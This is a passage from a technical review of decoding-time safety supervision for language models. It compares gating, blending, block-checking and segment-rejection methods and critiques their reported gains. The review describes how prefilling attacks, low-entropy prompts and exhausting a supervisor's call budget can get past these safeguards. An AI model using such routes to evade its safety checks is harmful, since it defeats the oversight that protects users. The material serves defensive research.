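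Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.38 to a minus sign and 0.22 to a plus sign, while the supervisor assigns 0.35 to minus and 0.40 to plus. The supervisor's weight is then α = 0.40 / 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.535. The blended probability is 0.535 × 0.35 + 0.465 × 0.38 = 0.364 for minus and 0.535 × 0.40 + 0.465 × 0.22 = 0.316 for plus, so BlendIn writes the minus sign, whereas Nudging would write the plus sign.

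The formula measures the supervisor's confidence, not its reliability. If the supervisor gave plus 0.80 and minus 0.10, α would rise to 0.70 and plus would win by 0.63 to 0.18. Once the supervisor's top probability exceeds about 0.63, its token wins whatever probabilities the base model assigns. BlendIn can therefore correct a wrong supervisor only when the supervisor's confidence is low.

The measured gains are small. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% on samples of 100 items, but the 50% gain is a rise from 10 correct responses to 15 on XSTest, and a reported 33% gain is a rise from three to four. On the full test sets, three pairs of models improved by 0 to 4% over Nudging, or at most two percentage points. GSM8K scores did not change for any pair. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gains are not statistically significant.

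The XSTest results are also inconsistent. With Nudging, the Llama → Gemma pair scored 0.10 on the 100-item sample and 0.90 on the full set. The reported error margins imply that the full set has about 250 prompts, so a score of 0.90 would mean about 25 failures. A sample of those prompts, scored the same way, could not contain the 90 failures that a score of 0.10 means. The two tests must have used different prompts or different scoring, and the paper does not explain which.

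The paper also reports two different GSM8K figures for the Qwen → Llama pair at the default settings, 0.29 in its main full-set results and 0.12 in its test of different settings. That gap is much larger than any improvement the method achieved on the full sets.

### Acting only when the supervisor is confident

Nudging and the entropy gate of Hu and colleagues depend on the base model's uncertainty. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the supervisor's uncertainty. Its method, TUSA (Trust-based Uncertainty Sparse Alignment), adds a gate to MARA, the dense accept-reject system of Zhang and colleagues.

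They first observe that MARA's small supervisor often assigns nearly equal probabilities to accepting and rejecting a token, on ordinary prompts as well as harmful ones. They interpret this as a sign that it is guessing. That interpretation may be too harsh, because MARA's training algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the network for keeping its choices somewhat random. Whatever the cause, a program that always follows the more probable verdict will reject a token whether the supervisor's probability of rejection is 51% or 99%.

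TUSA counts the supervisor's verdict on a candidate only if the product C × S reaches a threshold. C is the supervisor's confidence, log 2 − H, where H is the entropy of its accept and reject probabilities. C is 0 when those probabilities are 50–50, 0.02 at 60–40 and 0.37 at 90–10. S is a rarity score between 0 and 1, which is low for words such as "the" that appear in most documents. The program sets the threshold at a multiple of the average over the last ten tokens.

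If the score is too low, the program keeps the candidate regardless of the supervisor's decision, even when that candidate replaces a rejected one. For example, the supervisor may reject a rare noun, and the program may then accept the next candidate simply because it is a common word.

Rarity is a poor guide to words such as "not", which are common but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues reply that high confidence can make up for a low rarity score, but the confidence term C never exceeds 0.69. If "not" had a rarity score of 0.1, the product of the two would be at most 0.069. After ten tokens whose products averaged 0.2, a multiplier of 0.5 would set the threshold at 0.1, and the program would ignore the supervisor's verdict on "not" however confident it was. The gate is therefore most likely to skip such a word just after a run of high-scoring words.

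### TUSA's safety gains are mostly gains in helpfulness

According to the abstract, TUSA bypasses about 50% of alignment steps and raises safety preference by up to 15.6% over dense supervision and general preference by up to 12.0%. The dense baseline is MARA with the same trained supervisor. The five base models are instruction-trained and have 3 to 8 billion parameters; two are from the Llama family and three are versions of Mistral-7B. Two models from the Beaver-7B family score the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. On 100 human-labelled responses, their verdicts matched the human ones 81% of the time for helpfulness and 87% for harmlessness.

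"Safety preference" here is the preference rate from the MARA experiments, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness. The results differ when the two are scored separately. The table shows wins minus losses against MARA, in points, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Both (preference rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| BeaverTails | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 |
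| HarmfulQA | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 |

TUSA was less harmless than MARA in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The headline 15.6-point gain came from Mistral-7B-v0.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5. An operator mainly concerned with unsafe text would be wrong to treat that gain as an improvement in safety.

The preference rate rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but only four of the gains are more than twice their sampling error. The paper's reported errors are much smaller because they reflect variation between three repeated trials and leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited set of prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the gate separately for each model and dataset, with threshold multipliers from 0.38 to 1.5. A service that receives mixed requests would have to use one compromise setting.

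TUSA's gains depend on which tokens it supervises. It beat a gate that supervised the same share of tokens, chosen at random, by an average of 6.0 to 12.2 points, depending on the dataset. When the researchers removed the rarity score and relied on confidence alone, the gain over dense supervision fell from 4.5–11 points to 0–4.5 points, so confidence by itself accounted for little of the improvement.

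Gan and colleagues had even less success with a confidence gate, which accepted the supervisor's token only if the supervisor's top probability exceeded the base model's and the token was among the base model's leading candidates. The gate did worse than plain Nudging in six of nine tests. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen → Llama pair's score fell from 0.48 to 0.22.

The difference probably comes from the model each method falls back on when its gate stays closed. TUSA falls back on an instruction-trained model that already answers sensibly, while Gan and colleagues' method falls back on a pretrained model that often needs the supervisor's help even when the supervisor's confidence is low. A confidence gate is therefore a better choice when the base model is good enough to use alone.

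### Bypassed steps still need a check

TUSA's check rate is 100% because it has to run the supervisor to measure the supervisor's confidence. Bypassing a step avoids only the further evaluations that would follow a rejection. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced supervisor evaluations from 5.44 to 1.62 per step. The response was hardly any faster, because the base model took about 50 of the 54 milliseconds in each step.

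The comparison also depends on how well the dense system, MARA, was working, and it may have underperformed. Zhang and colleagues reported that MARA with Llama-3.1-8B beat the unsupervised model on PKU-SafeRLHF by 27 to 45 points, depending on the length of the shortlist. In Zhu and colleagues' test on the same dataset, TUSA beat MARA by 3.5 points but beat the unsupervised model by only 9.1. Preference rates do not add exactly, but if MARA had performed as published, TUSA's lead over the unsupervised model should have been much larger.

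The 5.44 evaluations per step also suggest that the dense baseline rejected too many candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that over 95% of accepted tokens were among the first three candidates, which suggests a much lower average. Zhu and colleagues count only "eligible" steps, a term they do not define, which may explain some of the gap. Part of TUSA's advantage may still come from the baseline's excessive rejections. Anyone comparing a sparse schedule with dense supervision should first check that the dense system reproduces its published gain over the base model alone.

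## Choosing which tokens to check

A gate can save checks only if it decides before the supervisor runs, which TUSA's confidence gate cannot do.

### What each gate has to compute

| Gate | When it opens | What it needs before it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Random | With a fixed probability | A random number |
| Position | At the first w tokens | The token's position |
| Entropy | When the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold | The base model's next-token probabilities |
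| Attention | When the base model's attention reaches far back | Its attention weights at the previous token |
| Disagreement | When two models' predictions differ | Next-token probabilities from both models |
| Learned trigger | When a classifier predicts failure | The base model's probabilities so far, and a classifier trained on labelled responses |

The random gate is mainly a baseline. In responses with three decisive tokens, a random gate that checks 20% of tokens would check all three less than 1% of the time.

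Besides plain entropy, Hu and colleagues tried the ratio of the current entropy to the previous token's entropy, which picks out sudden rises.

Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. Hu and colleagues select the attention heads (parallel units within each layer) that usually attend over the shortest distances and measure how far back they attend on average. A long distance suggests that the text is moving to a new point. The gate uses the previous token's weights because the next token does not exist yet. Many fast attention programs never store these weights, so reading them can slow the base model.

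A gate based on disagreement between the two models must run both at every token, so it can reduce interventions but not checks. The same is true of a gate based on the supervisor's confidence.

### How Hu and colleagues trained their value model

Hu and colleagues call their method Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA). Their value model is a copy of a pretrained language model, or of a reward model in the Llama versions, with an added layer that outputs one score. They trained it on about 117,000 prompts with responses from two public datasets, one on safety and one on general quality. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored each complete response.

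The training loss compares only the average prediction in a response with that final score R:

loss = ( (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_T) / T − R )²

This lets the predictions vary within a response, but it does not force them to be values in the strict sense. For a four-token response with a score of 4, predictions of 4, 4, 4, 4 and of 0, 0, 8, 8 both give zero loss. The usual method, which compares every prediction with R, has the right target in principle because, with enough data, the prediction that minimises its squared error is the average final score given the text so far. The argument for the new loss therefore rests on how well the trained models work in practice.

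Hu and colleagues tested their model by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into 200 responses. With Qwen3-1.7B on general prompts, the new model scored the phrase 4.5 to 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the response when it appeared a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model trained the usual way scored it only 1.2 to 1.7 below, although it reacted more strongly when the phrase came first. They take this as evidence that the new model credits the right tokens. But a true value function would also stay low after the phrase, because the finished response still contains it. The new model may be measuring local quality more than the likely outcome.

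### Entropy did best in the comparison of gates

When the gate is open, SIA applies an exponential tilt to the ten most probable candidates. When it is closed, the base model samples normally:

P′(v) = P(v) × exp(β V(v)) / Z if H > τ, and P(v) otherwise

Here H is the entropy, τ its threshold, and Z the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength β, called λ in the earlier formula, is 1 unless stated otherwise.

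To choose a gate, Hu and colleagues varied each gate type's threshold and plotted the average score against the share of steered tokens. They tested the small models Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on 100 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval.

Plain entropy gave the highest scores across nearly the whole range. Random selection did poorly, so steering fewer tokens does not help by itself. The position gate came close to entropy on harmful prompts at low rates, but its scores soon levelled off, and it did worse on general prompts. The attention gates gave less consistent gains.

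These gates all check every token at a rate of 100%, so the choice between them matters only at lower rates. With 100 prompts per dataset, small differences between curves are unreliable. The unsteered Qwen3-1.7B model averaged −6.47 on HEx-PHI in one of the paper's tests and −10.27 in another, probably because the prompt samples and random draws differed.

### How much steering was enough

The main tests used all 330 HEx-PHI prompts, all 805 from AlpacaEval and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Nearly every model scored highest when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. When a smaller value model steered a base model of 8 or 14 billion parameters, the best percentage of tokens to steer was often lower.

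A range of 20% to 80% is too wide to guide a designer, but the best entropy threshold varied much less, staying around 1.0 across models and tasks. With natural logarithms, three candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, which would open the gate. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, which is too low to open it.

The same threshold steered a larger share of tokens on harmful prompts, because the base models were more uncertain there. The check rate therefore varies with the traffic even when the operator keeps the threshold fixed. A burst of harmful requests would raise the supervisor's workload, possibly beyond the capacity planned from ordinary traffic.

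Steering about 20% of tokens with SIA matched best-of-8 sampling, which generates eight complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Hu and colleagues estimate the overhead at roughly 2 times ordinary decoding for SIA and 8 times for best-of-8. The SIA figure comes from running a value model as large as the base model ten times at one in every five tokens.

This count leaves out some work on both sides. SIA needs one pass to generate each token, and its value model must also process the 80% of tokens it does not steer, which makes 1 + 2 + 0.8 = 3.8 passes per token. Best-of-8 needs eight passes to generate and eight to score, or 16, so the ratio is still about a quarter. However, best-of-8 used the same small value model to pick its response. The larger reward model used to train that value model might have picked better responses, and SIA would then need more steering to match them.

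SIA's advantage was even larger in measured time. On an H200 GPU, adding it to best-of-n sampling with Qwen3-4B cut the time from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds at equal quality, but raised memory use from 8.6 to 19.7 GB. The test used a batch size of 1, so an operator who generated the n responses in parallel would probably save much less time.

### When steering every token lowers quality

Hu and colleagues also compared their value model with two older dense methods, ARGS (described above) and Transfer Q*, which scores a candidate by letting a model continue from it for several tokens. The table gives average reward scores when every token is steered. These scores have no natural zero.

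| Base model and dataset | No steering | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, usual loss | Value model, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

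Both older methods improved the scores on harmful prompts but scored below the unsteered Qwen model on AlpacaEval. The new value model also steered every token but raised the AlpacaEval score, so the older methods' decline came from the poor scores they used for steering, and not from steering every token alone. However, the comparison favours the new model because it was trained using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the older methods used reward models as small as the base models.

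When every token was steered, raising the guidance strength β considerably lowered the AlpacaEval scores of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Sparse steering could use a higher β and gave better results with it. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop under dense steering to noise in the value model and conflict with the base model's predictions.

For example, suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, and the value model wrongly scores one of the rare tokens 5 points above the rest. With β at 1, the tilt multiplies that token's weight by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 60%. Average scores in these tests ranged over more than 30 points, so an error of 5 is plausible. The entropy here is only 0.17, so an entropy gate set at 1.0 would stay closed and the tilt would not be applied. The gate prevents the value model's errors from changing the text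 wherever the base model is confident, but it also lets through harmful tokens that the base model writes confidently.

All these scores come from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It belongs to the same series as the reward model used in training, so the two may share errors, although Hu and colleagues call it independent. As a check, GPT-4o rated responses to 100 prompts per dataset on a scale from 1 to 10.

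| Judge and base model | HEx-PHI, dense | HEx-PHI, sparse | AlpacaEval, dense | AlpacaEval, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 12.86 | 12.66 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.49 | 5.33 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

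On harmful prompts, sparse steering roughly matched dense steering but did not beat it. Its clearest gains were on general prompts with the Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B at 9.04 on HEx-PHI, far above the 5.33 for the sparsely steered pretrained version. This gap seems to conflict with the paper's claim that SIA makes pretrained Llama models as safe as their instruction-trained versions.

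Neither judge counts unsafe responses. GPT-4o was told to give one overall score covering harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and detail, so a good average could hide a few very harmful answers.

### Why the first tokens matter for safety

The position gate's early success on harmful prompts fits an older finding. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to begin a refusal. A response that begins with "I can't help with that" usually continues as a refusal, and they found that promoting simple refusal openings in those tokens could make an unaligned model about as safe as an aligned one.

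Some systems protect only the first few tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites SafeDecoding, which protects the first two, and MOGU, which protects the first five. In a 500-token response, that is a check rate of 1% or less.

Qi and colleagues also explain that anything that makes a response open without a refusal can defeat shallow alignment. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker supplies the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests SafeDecoding and the paper's own method, NGSD, against such attacks. The table gives the share of harmful responses from Vicuna-7B. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN are attacks that rewrite the prompt.

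| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | 10 tokens prefilled | 40 tokens prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 76% | 86% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 0% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| NGSD | 4% | 6% | 2% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

SafeDecoding stopped nearly all the attacks on the prompt but almost none of the prefilling attacks, probably because its protected tokens come after the supplied opening, when the response has already begun to comply. SafeDecoding and NGSD use different safety models, but that explains little of the gap, since SafeDecoding still let through 54% to 58% of the prefilling attacks when it used NGSD's safety model.

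The same pattern explains why the position gate's benefit levels off as it checks more tokens. Its first few checks cover the choice to refuse or comply, and later ones cover ordinary tokens in a response whose direction is mostly set. The gate cannot catch a response that turns harmful after the last check. The entropy gate also checked mostly early tokens on HEx-PHI, but it spread its checks more evenly on AlpacaEval, where no single early choice determines the quality of the answer.

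The decisive position also depends on training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before a token that determines its response. The difference between the trained and untrained models was spread over that assessment and peaked near that token, so a gate covering the first five tokens would miss most of the difference.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm is easier to detect later in a response. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into unfinished responses and applied a simple classifier to the model's internal states there. The later the marker appeared, the more easily the classifier could separate harmful from harmless text. A first-token gate therefore acts when a change has the most effect but the evidence of harm is weakest. A designer could combine the two rules by always checking the first several tokens and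 checking later ones only when entropy is high, though Hu and colleagues leave combined gates to future work.

### Waiting for disagreement to build up

NGSD uses a disagreement gate. A small model from the same family, given extra safety training, predicts each next token alongside the base model. The program measures the difference between the two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the difference to a running total that shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. When the total reaches a threshold, the program shifts the base model's probabilities towards the safety model's for one token and resets the total.

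Suppose the total keeps half its size at each step and the threshold is 1. A single disagreement of 0.6 fades to 0.3 and then 0.15, and the gate stays closed. Three in a row bring the total to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the gate opens at the third. This filters out brief differences in wording but can delay the intervention by a few tokens.

Shen, Lv and colleagues compared this rule with a moving average of the same disagreement. At a threshold of 1.0, NGSD's rule let 4% of GCG attacks through, while the moving average let through 96%, the same as with no defence. They conclude that their rule is less sensitive to the threshold. But an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so the moving average almost never triggered an intervention. At a threshold of 0.5, neither rule let any GCG attacks through, but the moving average let through 14% of PAIR attacks, against 2% for NGSD's rule.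 A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both rules intervene equally often.

Selective intervention largely preserved the model's maths ability. Llama3.1-8B solved 81.5% of GSM8K maths problems without a defence, 78.8% with NGSD and 69.1% with SSD, an earlier method that blends the two models' predictions throughout the response. Interventions took 5.5 seconds in total with NGSD, compared with 31.6 with SSD, but output rose only from 17.0 to 17.8 tokens per second because both models still ran at every token.

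### Where the decisive tokens fall in mathematics

Two studies of mathematical reasoning give a closer look at which tokens matter. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, paired a pretrained model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion. They measured disagreement as

s = −Σ P_small(v) log P_large(v)

which is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one finds unlikely.

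Most of the disagreement fell on very few tokens. The largest spikes in disagreement were most common about 5% of the way through a response and much less common by 20%. They often coincided with high entropy. Words that steer a solution, such as "first", "suppose" and "wait", made up 1.9% of the tokens the researchers could classify, but 14% of the classifiable tokens at the spikes.

The researchers then let the large model write single tokens at the spikes. The gate opened when s exceeded both a fixed threshold and a multiple of its average over the last 64 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

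| Method | Tokens written by the large model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 13.0% |
| Random gate | 25% | 26.4% |
| First tokens only | 25% | 25.7% |
| Disagreement gate | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Disagreement gate | about 13% | 52.4% |
| Entropy gate | about 8% | 65.8% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 78.1% |

The choice of tokens mattered, since 4% chosen by disagreement beat 25% chosen at random or by position. The paper presents the entropy gate as a practical substitute for the disagreement gate because it avoids running the large model at every step. In these results, the entropy gate was also more accurate, even with fewer interventions. The reason is unclear, but the result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' preference for entropy.

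The interventions rarely caused harm. At the 13% rate, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct answer in eight attempts to at least one, and only 3 went the other way. This measure misses smaller losses, such as a fall from eight correct attempts to one.

### A learned trigger with a cooldown and a call budget

Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, tested whether a small model's uncertainty predicts that its final answer will be wrong. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a failing response above a successful one, where 0.5 is random guessing. Entropy at a single token reached only 0.53 on GSM8K. A simple classifier reached 0.86 using 85 features of the whole response, such as the average, spread and trend of the model's confidence.

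This is consistent with the success of entropy gates. A high-entropy token can be a good place to intervene even if its entropy is a weak predictor of whether the response will fail, because the model may choose well there without help. In the study by Shen, Sheng and colleagues, the average of the 100 highest entropies in a response also predicted failure on GSM8K fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82.

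The classifier's AUC rose from 0.60 after 16 tokens to 0.82 after 128, but changing a token had less effect as the response grew. An early trigger often intervenes in responses that need no correction, but by the time a late one fires, the small model may already be well into a wrong solution.

When the predicted risk crosses a threshold, a stronger model writes a short passage and the small model continues. Three limits control the calls, with these default settings:

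- **A warm-up** of 16 tokens prevents any call before the classifier has some evidence.
- **A cooldown** of 8 tokens follows each call. Without it, the small model's uncertainty about continuing someone else's text could trigger another call at once.
- **A call budget** allows at most three calls per response.

The cooldown and the budget both limit the kind of cascade that Gan and colleagues described.

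The learned trigger raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K from 47.8% to 88.8%, while the best fixed schedule reached 75.0%. But the trigger used an average of 195 tokens from the stronger model per problem, compared with 91 for the fixed schedule. When the stronger model instead answered the problems with high predicted risk in full, and no others, accuracy was 87.8% with 185 tokens. With 200 test problems, that one-point difference is well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from identifying which problems need help, with little added by choosing when to help within a response.

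On the harder MATH-500 problems, the trigger beat the best fixed schedule for three of five pairs of models and did worse for the other two. On these problems, its AUC after 128 tokens was only 0.57 to 0.59. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using the trigger only where the AUC reaches 0.70, and they warn that a classifier trained on one kind of task may not work on another.

### Why these results may not carry over to safety

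In both studies, the small model fails because it lacks skill, and its uncertainty is a partial sign of this. But a model that complies with a harmful request may have all the skill it needs and no uncertainty about the next word. Hu and colleagues found higher entropy on harmful prompts, which is encouraging for entropy gates, but those prompts were plain requests, not attempts to defeat the gate. Unlike someone writing a maths problem, an attacker can choose the prompt, and sometimes the opening of the answer, to keep the model's entropy low.

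On mathematical benchmarks, a solution that goes wrong and recovers still earns full marks for its final answer, so a trigger can fire late. In a chat product, a good ending does not undo a dangerous instruction the reader has already seen. Mathematical benchmarks also reward a high average, so a gate that misses one failure in twenty does well on them, but the same gate may be unacceptable where a single miss is serious.

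Settings that suit mathematics can therefore be wrong for safety. A 16-token warm-up skips the tokens in which an aligned model usually begins its refusal. A call budget is riskier, because an attacker could use up three calls with harmless but confusing text and leave the rest of the response unsupervised. A safety system that needs a budget should stop the response when the calls run out.

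## Checking several tokens at once and going back

A gate reduces supervisor calls by leaving some tokens unchecked. Checking tokens in batches also reduces calls, but still covers every token. The base model writes a block of k tokens, the supervisor checks the block in one pass, and the program keeps the text up to the first rejected token.

### One pass for a whole block

In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens don't change the scores of earlier ones, so one pass over 20 tokens gives the same 20 scores as 20 separate calls. The pass takes little longer than checking one token if the GPU has spare capacity.

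The supervisor needs to produce a score at every token. Some guards read a passage and give one yes-or-no verdict per call, so they can reject a block but can't show where the problem starts.

After a rejection, the program puts a replacement at that position and deletes the rest of the block, because the base model wrote those later tokens as a continuation of the rejected one. Suppose the supervisor has a 2% chance of rejecting each token, given that it accepted all the earlier ones. With blocks of 20, the average number of tokens kept, counting the replacement, is

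(1 − 0.98²⁰) / 0.02 = 16.6

The supervisor accepts the whole block 67% of the time. To produce a 500-token response, the base model has to write about 600 tokens.

The table shows how the balance changes with k. As in the earlier timing example, the base model takes 20 ms per token, each supervisor call takes 20 ms, and the base model waits for each verdict.

| Block length k | Tokens kept per block | Supervisor calls for 500 tokens | Total time | Wait for the first words |
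|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 20.0 s | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 4.8 | 104 | 12.5 s | 0.12 s |
| 10 | 9.1 | 55 | 12.0 s | 0.22 s |
| 20 | 16.6 | 30 | 12.6 s | 0.42 s |
| 50 | 31.8 | 16 | 16.0 s | 1.02 s |
| 100 | 43.4 | 12 | 23.3 s | 2.02 s |

Blocks of 10 take 12 seconds, the same as the earlier schedule that checked only 20% of tokens and met no rejections, but here every drafted token gets a verdict. (The count assumes that the replacement is acceptable. A careful program would place it at the start of the next block, where the supervisor can judge it.)

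Beyond a certain length, larger blocks mostly produce text that the program throws away. The number of tokens kept can never exceed 50 at this rejection rate, however long the block. If the rejection rate rises to 8%, blocks of 20 take 20.7 seconds, about as long as checking each token in turn, and the best length falls to about 5. For low rejection rates, a good approximation to the fastest length is

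k ≈ √( 2s / (b × p) )

where s is the time of one supervisor call, b the time of one base-model step and p the chance of rejection per token. This gives 10 for the 2% example and 17 for a supervisor that takes three times as long. A guard that takes only 2 ms gives 3, so long blocks are worthwhile mainly with slow supervisors.

The formula assumes that rejections are spread evenly across the response. If they cluster in one difficult passage, the program will discard most of each block there, so shortening the blocks after a rejection would work better. Like sparse checks, blocks reduce waiting time but not arithmetic, and the supervisor also has to process tokens that the program later deletes.

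### Speculative decoding and what it preserves

This technique comes from speculative decoding, a way to speed up a large model that *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large target model scores them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability

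min(1, p / q)

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the remaining steps. At the first rejection, the program draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(p − q, 0) and discards the later draft tokens. If the target accepts the whole block, the program samples one bonus token from the target's distribution. With a 2% rejection rate, the bonus would raise the average from 16.6 to 17.3 tokens per block of 20.

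The output has exactly the same distribution as text from the target model alone. For example, suppose the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the target model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program accepts a drafted "yes" half the time, so "yes" appears in the output 30% of the time. It always accepts a drafted "no", which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects a drafted "yes" and replaces it with "no", the only alternative. This brings the total for "no" to 70%, which matches the target model.

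Because the standard acceptance rule reproduces the target model's output distribution exactly, the draft model can't make the output more or less safe. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) tested an aligned draft model under this rule. The output still followed the unaligned target's distribution, and the rule rejected so many of the draft's tokens that most of the speed advantage was lost. To make the output safer, a method has to change the acceptance rule or add a separate check.

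Some systems already relax the acceptance rule for speed. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) gives the example of "typical acceptance", which lets more drafted tokens through. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), relaxed rules hardly affect general benchmarks but have much larger effects on behaviour under attack. The paper's method, SecureSD, verifies early tokens more strictly, which fits the earlier evidence that a model often settles on refusing or complying in its first few words. The paper reports that SecureSD reduces attack success by up to 92.4% compared with existing speculative methods, while keeping 99.8% of the speedup. An operator who uses speculative decoding should find out which acceptance rule the serving software applies, because a benchmark of general ability may not show weaker resistance to attack.

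### CARDS ends segments where the model becomes uncertain

Segment-level rejection goes further than block scoring. The program scores each segment once, and if it rejects the segment, it discards all of it and has the base model generate another. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in its method, CARDS, so that a reward model trained on complete responses rarely has to score text that stops mid-thought.

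CARDS therefore ends a segment where the base model's next-token entropy reaches a threshold. The reasoning is that a model is usually confident within a phrase and less certain about how the next one begins. The reward model scores every segment, whereas an entropy gate skips some checks. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold that divides a response into 5 to 10 segments, and suggest a limit of about 32 tokens per segment. They used thresholds of 2.0 and 3.0, depending on the model.

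CARDS accepts a segment with probability

min( 1, exp( (r − τ) / β ) )

where r is the reward for the response up to the end of the segment, τ the current threshold and β a tolerance, set to 0.7. The threshold rises steadily towards a target score as the response gets longer. It starts halfway between that target and the reward model's score for the prompt alone. If the prompt scores 2.5 and the target is 8.5, the threshold starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 halfway through. At that point, CARDS always accepts a segment that scores 7.0 or more, accepts one that scores 6.3 with probability 37%, and one that scores 5.6 with probability 14%.

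Li and colleagues tested CARDS on two 7-billion-parameter models, each with a reward model of similar size. The table shows results on HH-RLHF prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens.

| Base model and method | Base-model calls per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Llama-7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
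| Llama-7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |
| Mistral-7B, best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 244.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 |

CARDS took 68% to 80% less time than the other two methods, but those methods were slow. ARGS scored 40 candidates at every token in this comparison, while the ARGS result described earlier used ten. CARDS also generates at least 6.5 tokens for each one it keeps with Llama and 4.3 with Mistral, so it discards about four-fifths of its text. The base model in the 2% example generated 1.2 tokens for each one kept. CARDS rejects so often because it searches for high-scoring text, whereas a guard only has to remove unsafe text.

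Judges preferred the text produced with the search. For Llama, GPT-4 rated the responses 6.28 out of 10 with CARDS and 5.26 without it. For Mistral, the ratings were 7.65 and 7.05. The safety results were much weaker.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Llama-7B alone | Llama-7B with CARDS | Mistral-7B alone | Mistral-7B with CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 prompts) | 100% | 93% | 71% | 63% |
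| SafeRLHF (200 prompts) | 96% | 91% | 85% | 82% |

The abstract's "over 90% win-ties" in utility and safety benchmarks could therefore be misleading. The figure counts every comparison that CARDS wins or ties, and CARDS can win by being more helpful while most of the attacks still succeed. The attacks may still succeed partly because CARDS can choose only among segments the base model writes. If the model almost always complies with a harmful request, drawing another segment will usually produce another compliant one.

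### STARS uses fixed lengths

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) keeps the acceptance rule and rising threshold of CARDS but gives every segment the same number of tokens. The conference version argues against basing segments on uncertainty because a model can be confident and wrong, and because segments of different lengths use the hardware poorly when many responses are generated at the same time.

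The objection about confident errors applies more strongly to entropy gates, which never send such errors to the supervisor. CARDS does send them, but a confident segment can continue until it reaches the length limit, so the supervisor may check it later and a rejection may discard more text.

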